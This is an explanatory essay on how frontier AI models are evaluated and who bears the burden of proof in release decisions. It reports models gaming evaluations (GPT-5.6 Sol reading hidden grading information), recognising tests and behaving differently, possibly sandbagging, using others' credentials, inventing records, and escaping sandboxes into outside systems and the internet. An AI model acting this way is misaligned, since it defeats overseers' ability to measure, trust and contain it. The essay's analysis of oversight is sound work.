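Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to do something dangerous. Failing to do so doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, because they may have used poor instructions, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. How much a reassuring result proves therefore depends on how well the testers drew out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation.

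*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, and shows how hard such results are to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

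Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had expected much higher rates. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

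The rest of the data looked somewhat better for the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the count of four against five, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

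An authority deciding from this trial needs to know how much help counts as serious and who has to prove it. The probabilities below for doubling and tripling are approximations based on the published interval, and each side has to prove its case with 95% certainty.

| "Serious help" means | Probability that AI helped that much | If the authority must prove serious help | If the developer must disprove it |
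|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase in success | 86% | Release | No release |
| At least doubling success | 13% | Release | No release |
| At least tripling success | 1% | Release | Release |

In the first two rows, the burden of proof decides the outcome, because the authority hasn't shown that the models are dangerous and the developer hasn't shown that they are safe. A headline that the trial "found no significant effect" would be true in both cases but wouldn't settle either. The standard of proof also matters. If the authority had to prove only that some help was more likely than not, it would win in the first row.

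The trial also illustrates the elicitation problem. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their cells, although the models could have examined one. Models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, which a novice could not easily spot. Participants who used AI more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving. But the trial supplied a laboratory and materials that a real novice would have to obtain, so it may overstate how far such a person would get.

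### When the score depends on how cheating counts

A regulator might avoid some of these difficulties by setting a limit on a standard measure of ability, such as the time horizon used by the research nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, for example, the model found hidden information about the tests that would grade its work. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with an invented limit of one 40-hour working week.

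| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fail |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of the three figures is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

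The right scoring rule depends on what the limit is for. A stolen answer is worthless to a company that wants to know whether a model can do useful software work, but a regulator worried about the model breaking into computer systems may find the theft more relevant than anything else it did. METR's normal method gives a model a lower score if it cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, which makes it easier for the model to stay under a limit on ability. A regulator that uses such a limit should at least set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, and treat frequent cheating as a reason to distrust the score.

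METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied mostly on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test results shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. That may have been a good judgement, but a regulator could not have reached it from the test score alone.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike drugs, AI models can behave differently because they are being tested, and the newest figures suggest that they often recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published on November 3. They tested whether six models obeyed warnings during programming tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test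 cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

Surprisingly, all six models obeyed warnings less often in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. When a model correctly guessed that it should obey warnings, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it obeyed 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

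An earlier study found the opposite effect. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained models not to lie, withhold information or break rules in secret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that such behavior fell from 13% to 0.4% in its o3 model, though OpenAI cautions that growing awareness of tests may have distorted the results. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, a model misbehaved more when the researchers removed the thought of being tested from its reasoning, and less when they added it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested.

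Because the bias can go either way, a regulator cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help rank them. A ranking alone is not enough for approval, since the best of several models may be unacceptable.

In the earlier worked example, a test that passed 95% of acceptable applications and 10% of unacceptable ones had a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Suppose a dangerous model recognises that test 70% of the time and then behaves exactly as a safe one would. It would pass about 70% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.4. An authority that was 90% sure the model was safe would be 92.5% sure after a pass, instead of 98.8%. Testing the model again in the same way would add very little evidence.

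It is pessimistic to assume that a model hides dangerous capabilities or bad behavior during tests, but testers may not be able to rule it out. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning cannot rule this out, because the model might recognise a test without mentioning it. METR found the visible cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behavior. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since they may have learned to hide their misbehavior.

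Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. OpenAI replays anonymised real conversations with new models, but a model can still notice inconsistencies when another program simulates its tools. OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model behaves badly. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. This search finds failures better than a fixed test does, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the agents look for failures instead of sampling ordinary use.

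### How a safety case works

No single test can show that a model is safe, so a developer has to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. One way to do this openly is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

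A safety case starts with a precise claim. It includes an argument for why the claim would follow from certain evidence, and the assumptions that must also be true. A reviewer looks for gaps. Here is a small, invented case for a model offered only as a hosted service.

| Part | What the developer submits | What a reviewer should question |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, access to the model will not double an untrained person's chance of completing the laboratory work for a particular dangerous virus, compared with using the internet | The claim leaves out trained people and other viruses |
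| Argument | The model gives untrained people little practical help, and the service would stop most of those who tried | Both reasons may fail for the same cause |
| Evidence on ability | In a laboratory trial of the unfiltered model, success was 1.1 times as likely, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.7 | Would participants with more practice have got more help? |
| Evidence on safeguards | In 100 simulated attempts at misuse, filters stopped 90 and staff monitoring the service caught 9 of the other 10 | Did the testers try what real attackers would try? |
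| Assumptions | Nobody steals the weights, and no update or new tool makes the model much more capable | What happens to the approval if either assumption fails? |

The trial result meets the claim because its whole interval is below 2. The evidence on safeguards seems to add a large margin, since only one of 100 attempts got through. The upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7%, and the developer could lower it by running more simulations.

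The weakest part of the case is an unlisted assumption that people in the tests got as much out of the model as a determined user would. Both halves of the argument depend on it. Someone with months of practice might get much better laboratory advice than the trial's participants did, and the same skill might help that person disguise requests from the filters and the monitoring staff. The two halves therefore provide less protection than if they could only fail separately. Another 1,000 simulated attempts by the same testers would tighten the 4.7% bound but would not address this weakness. Bringing in new testers, giving them months instead of days and paying them for each success would help more.

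Reviewers of a safety case still need a standard of proof, because when they find a weakness in its argument, they have to decide whether it is serious enough to refuse approval. But they can point to the disputed step, which is much harder to do with a long list of test scores.

### OpenAI's plan for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying this approach during training, before any decision about release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its performance. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

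The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would also track how often a model recognises tests and set limits that block further progress, but that the guidelines do not cover deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside users.

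A company sets these rules for itself. It writes the safety case, chooses the reviewers and decides how much doubt to accept. A written case is still better than none, because employees and outside auditors can later check whether the company kept to its own argument.

### Does a safety case invite advocacy?

Some safety engineers distrust safety cases because the author has to argue for a conclusion. Nancy Leveson of MIT has warned that people who set out to show a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and has argued that they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

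The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the danger.

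An AI developer has a strong incentive to argue that its model is safe, because delaying a release may lose it billions. It can also choose which of many tests to report. Lawyers argue for one side too, but a court hears from both. If only the developer examines its safety case, no one argues the other side.

According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, OpenAI's guidelines have an employee who did not write the safety case look for flaws in it and write a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. This process should catch careless reasoning. It is less convincing as a safeguard against commercial pressure, because the author, the critic and the people with vetoes all work for the same company.

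### Grading outside audits

Outside auditors could be a more independent opponent, but only if they can see enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and they consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

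The scale is useful because it separates the strength of a conclusion from the quality of the evidence behind it. An auditor might be 99% sure that a model is safe if the company reported its data honestly, but have no way to check whether it did. A regulator that requires a high probability of safety should therefore also state the level of audit it will accept. Level 4 is currently unavailable, so every approval would have to rely partly on the developer's honesty.

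METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this dependence arises. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to information about internal incidents, under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the report before publication. The review did not change METR's conclusions. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

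Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true, for example after a major update. Without such a rule, approval could rest on evidence about an earlier version of the model. During the eight-week biology trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1.

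## Burdens and standards in the AI release decisions of 2025 and 2026

American law does not generally require developers to prove a frontier model safe before releasing it, so without proof either way, the model is released by default. Yet in 2025 and 2026 developers repeatedly treated models as dangerous without proof that they were, and in June 2026 the U.S. government forced one model offline and delayed another.

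### Company rules that count doubt against the model

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards that do this during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

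Both companies have applied these thresholds without proof that a model had reached them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards meant for models that could seriously help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

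In both cases the burden of proof was on the claim that the model was harmless. This mattered because the biology trial in the previous section tested leading models from the same period and neither proved nor ruled out that they doubled novices' success. A company that waited for proof of serious help to novices would have released these models without special safeguards. More than a year later, the public evidence still doesn't show whether the safeguards were necessary.

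A later case had a clearer outcome. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By OpenAI's later judgement, the precaution was correct. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

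Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every capable model, because a test that doesn't find a capability can't prove that the model lacks it. OpenAI must therefore tolerate some unstated amount of doubt. If it adds safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that a model is Critical exceeds 5%, the cost rule implies that missing a Critical model is 19 times as bad as adding needless safeguards to one that isn't. If it acts only above 20%, the ratio is 4.

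A model that fails this first step can still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after rating it Critical, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. As in American asylum law, a second decision follows the first, but here the first step is the strict one. The second decision is whether the safeguards are good enough. The default is still no release, but the standard, "sufficiently minimized," has no fixed meaning and no probability attached.

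The safeguards also cause false denials. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions and warned that the protections on the general version might mistake legitimate work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These protections can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but if another company's software is calling the model, the task stops. Unlike the drugs that companies never develop, these false denials leave a record, so OpenAI could check a random sample of stopped tasks and publish the share that were harmless.

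### Judges in their own cases

In all these decisions, the company that wanted to release the model produced the evidence, chose the standard and ruled on the result. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Outsiders have more reason to believe some of these rulings than others. A company that rates its own model as possibly Critical accepts delay and extra expense, so the rating is fairly credible, although it also advertises how powerful the model is. A finding that the safeguards are good enough lets the company start selling, so an outside judge would add the most to that ruling.

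A company can also change the rule. Anthropic's policy used to commit it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the version it adopted in February 2026 drops that commitment when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument is that a pause prevents less harm if a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, which makes L smaller in the cost rule. That may be true of any one company, but if every developer reasons this way, they all release, and the harm that each of them discounted happens.

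Companies do sometimes decide against releasing their own models. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave access in phases. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that people saw this as responsible but objects that the public relies on the discretion of a few executives. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

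OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. Users had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the benefit they lost, B in the cost rule, was only the improvement from one version to the next for a few weeks. Holding back an update sacrifices much less benefit than holding back a company's first product of its kind. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a refusal left it with nothing to sell.

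Outside assessors now see more of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four organizations what it calls deep access to its internal systems. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers and checking whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors examine and report, but OpenAI still decides what to release.

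### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) gives several agencies 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers. The measurement will include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to covered models and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who get the models early.

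The access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those trusted partners. The partners may receive the model before the public does, so the public could wait longer, though people often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The order has no test of safety, so nobody has the burden of proof. The threshold determines only which models the government would like to see, and it depends only on cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological virus would not be covered. The order gives no grounds for refusing a covered model and no rule about what happens if the government still has doubts after 30 days.

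Section 3(c) provides that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this limit applies only to that section. Other clauses leave agencies with all the powers they have under other laws and give companies no new right to sue. An official who wanted to stop a release could therefore use a different law, such as one on export controls.

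The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but has not published it. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

The one real advantage of a secret threshold is that developers can't train a model to score just below it. But a secret standard can't discourage companies from submitting products that will fail, as a known one does. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the government publishes the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, and keeps only the detailed tests secret. Export controls on encryption are a precedent, since for decades they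 used published key lengths while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

The framework's one known exception is for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework restricts these models after release. Nobody can recall published weights, so only a review before publication could have much effect, and that review is voluntary for American developers.

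### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards so that the public can use it. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it saw no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals.

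The official concern was that someone could jailbreak Fable, meaning get around its safeguards. Another private company had warned of this. According to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence, without any report of an expert evaluation. The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that nobody had shown it even a limited jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

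Anthropic also claimed that it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and received assurances that the model was safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report by The Information that the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic told them of the planned release. The government has not published its account of the evidence, so this version comes mostly from the company and unnamed sources.

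The June 12 order reversed the default that Fable stayed available unless the government acted. Fable now stayed off until Anthropic could persuade officials to allow it again, in private talks and without a published standard to meet. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Fable came back a few days later, after a shutdown of 19 days by De Mooy's count and 18 by others. The new version had tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models.

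Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute and opposes licensing, concludes that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic says it did cooperate. It better supports the worry that cooperation offers no protection. If the government isn't bound by its officials' lack of objection, a developer gains little certainty by going to them first.

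Some critics doubt that safety was the main reason for the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the government had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order continued this feud. Without written reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a political decision or an honest one based on secret evidence.

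SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reports that a company that lost access has sued. In the nearest precedent, from the 1990s, a student named Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's rule requiring a licence to publish strong encryption software. A federal judge held that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The government loosened its rules before the appeals ended, so courts have never finally settled how much it would have to prove in such a case.

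### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. On June 26, it announced a preview limited to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". He wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

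According to The Information, two White House offices made the request. After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. The legal default was still release, but with Anthropic's models switched off, OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission. The restricted phase lasted about two weeks.

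Adding agencies makes a review stricter even if no single agency raises its standard. Suppose each of four agencies would object to a harmless release one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. If any one of them can hold it up, 34% of harmless releases will be delayed. This arrangement also catches a larger share of dangerous models. If each agency would independently spot one 60% of the time, all four would miss it only 2.6% of the time. Nobody appears to have chosen this trade deliberately, and whether it is a good one depends on the error-cost ratio.

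Customers had even less information than OpenAI. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organizations have access to models on the approved list, and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing those organizations. A small firm that could use the model to defend its systems may be wrongly denied access without ever having applied.

### A watchdog paid for by the industry

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

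The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a process in which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary until the process had been shown to work, and would then become a condition of release in the United States, moving the burden of proof to developers.

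The 30-day limit would require a rule for inconclusive results. The 1938 drug law allowed a new drug to go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline, until a 1962 law ended that. De Mooy wants the 1938 rule for AI, so that a developer could release a model when the limit expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would protect developers from endless delay, but it would also give a developer with a weak model a reason to answer questions slowly. Pausing the 30 days while reviewers wait for an answer would mostly solve this.

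The Council's paper is more concerned with funding. It compares a watchdog funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which the issuers of the securities paid for their ratings. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but critics still complain of conflicts of interest. The paper proposes that only neutral funders pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested", while letting the industry pay for shared testing equipment. This addresses the standard of proof but not access, because even a well-funded, independent tester can examine only what a developer agrees to show it, unless the law guarantees more.

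### Bills before Congress

Two House members released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The draft runs to more than 250 pages and relies on transparency, independent audits and security testing. It would cover models based on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy thinks compute is useful for choosing which models to examine but inadequate for defining danger, because cheap additional training can change what a model can do without crossing the threshold.

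Other bills differ in when the government could act, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes them:

- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists and would bar the release of superintelligence.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
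- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

The first would bar release of the most advanced systems by default. The third requires that a disaster already be happening, so proof is easy but comes late. The FRONTIER Act falls between them, and its standard is ambiguous in the same way as asylum law. The Act does not settle how large a risk counts as catastrophic or how sure the Secretary must be of the facts. "Imminent" is also a hard standard to meet for a model whose dangers may appear only after months of misuse.

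Democrats won both houses in November, and Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors, has been rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that her new outline would leave more protective state laws in force. Any of these bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

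### Promises, audits and disclosure

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. After a follow-up meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire an outside auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that quotes the White House statement.

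An auditor can therefore start work before the standards exist. The accord may still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a developer would still have the burden of proof, but might find it easier to show that the developer had been careless.

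The European Union's AI Act also lets developers release models without permission, but it imposes duties on them and gives the European Commission strong powers after release. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer can rebut this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so it has the burden of persuasion on that question. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

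Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can run its own evaluation of a model and demand safeguards if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted or recalled where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's burden is lighter than the one the FRONTIER Act would put on the Commerce Secretary, because a concern is easier to establish than an imminent catastrophe.

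California, New York and Illinois have passed audit and disclosure laws for frontier developers. California's law, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents. Developers therefore have to produce evidence, but they don't have to persuade anyone that the model is safe.

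In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have gone further than California by prohibiting release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version that follows California's approach more closely and takes effect in January 2027.

### The rules compared

The table lists each decision or rule by the error it mainly risks, given its default and its judge.

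| Decision or rule | If nobody proves anything | Who has to prove what | Standard | Who judges | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating of Astra, August 2026 | Treat as Critical | OpenAI's staff: that Astra is below the threshold | "Rule out", with no number | OpenAI | False denial, through needless safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | No release | OpenAI's staff: that safeguards work | "Sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI | False approval |
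| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Pause | Anthropic's staff: adequate safeguards | Company thresholds | Anthropic | False denial |
| Anthropic's policy since then, without a significant lead | No promise to pause | Nobody, before the company may continue | None that forces a pause | Anthropic | False approval |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | OpenAI's staff: that it stays within its authorization | Unstated | OpenAI | False denial |
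| Executive Order 14409 | Release | Nobody | Classified, and only for coverage | NSA director on coverage, company on release | False approval |
| Fable 5 after June 12 | No access | Anthropic: whatever would satisfy officials | Unpublished | Commerce Department | False denial |
| GPT-5.6 preview | No access | OpenAI and each customer: that access is acceptable | Unpublished | Several agencies | False denial |
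| FINRA-style body, final stage (proposed) | No release without review | Developer: acceptable test results | Undecided | Industry-funded body | False approval if funders have influence |
| FRONTIER Act orders (proposed) | Release | Government: imminent catastrophic risk | A finding by the Secretary | Commerce Secretary | False approval |
| September accord | Release | Companies: that they have internal controls | Due by January 31, 2027 | Auditor hired by the companies | False approval |
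| EU AI Act | Release | Commission: grounds to intervene | "Serious and substantiated concern" for safeguards | Commission | False approval |
| State disclosure laws | Release | State: that a developer broke its duties | Set by each law | State authorities and courts | False approval |

No one in the table has stated a required probability or an error-cost ratio. In practice, the two government interventions whose standards had the least basis in law were the strictest. The same government had a voluntary framework with no power to refuse release and an export order that could shut off a model overnight. It had no intermediate measure, such as a short suspension that lapses unless officials produce evidence.

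### Which decisions were mistaken

The clearest mistakes happened before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20, a model in training used a configuration error to get around network restrictions and reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's account. OpenAI no longer connects frontier model training to the live internet and has built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

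In both cases, someone at OpenAI had in effect approved the conditions under which the models ran, and those approvals were wrong by the company's own standards. No release rule in the table would have prevented them, although the FRONTIER Act would cover development and internal use. California has sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet.

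Cutting off Americans from Fable 5 looks like a false denial under the order itself, which covered only foreign nationals. But this doesn't prove the government was wrong about the danger, since officials may have feared misuse by anyone and used export controls because no other power was available. Fable 5's return doesn't prove the government was wrong either, because the model came back with tighter safeguards. Similarly, we can't infer from GPT-6.2 Astra how GPT-6.1 would have behaved.

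An authority that shuts down a product without recording its evidence has made a mistake even if the product turns out to be dangerous, because nobody can learn from the decision. Future reviews may be no better recorded. De Mooy notes reports that, days after the executive order, the administration told the government's AI testing center to stop publishing its assessments.

It is also too early to judge the release of GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the release created a 5% chance per year of a catastrophic attack. Astra would still have a 98.7% chance of getting through its first three months without one, compared with 100% for a harmless model. A clean record until December would therefore be almost no evidence that the release was safe. Ordinary failures, such as blocked work and minor misuse, will show up much sooner.

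Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control, and that the public might never get some of them. Neither company has announced a general halt. If they withhold such a model, outsiders will not learn what it could have done for them, so they may never be able to judge the decision. Its developers could still use it, and Anthropic warned that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk.

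## Where the burden should fall for AI systems

On October 6, 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, said on a podcast that AI companies should face the same test as drug companies. A company with a new medicine has to "convince the FDA", he said, which takes "about $1 billion worth of work". According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he added that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". IT之家's *“AI 教父”辛顿提议 AI 行业建立 FDA 式审批机制*, a Chinese report, gives one reason for his urgency as his guess that things would be far worse within a year or two.

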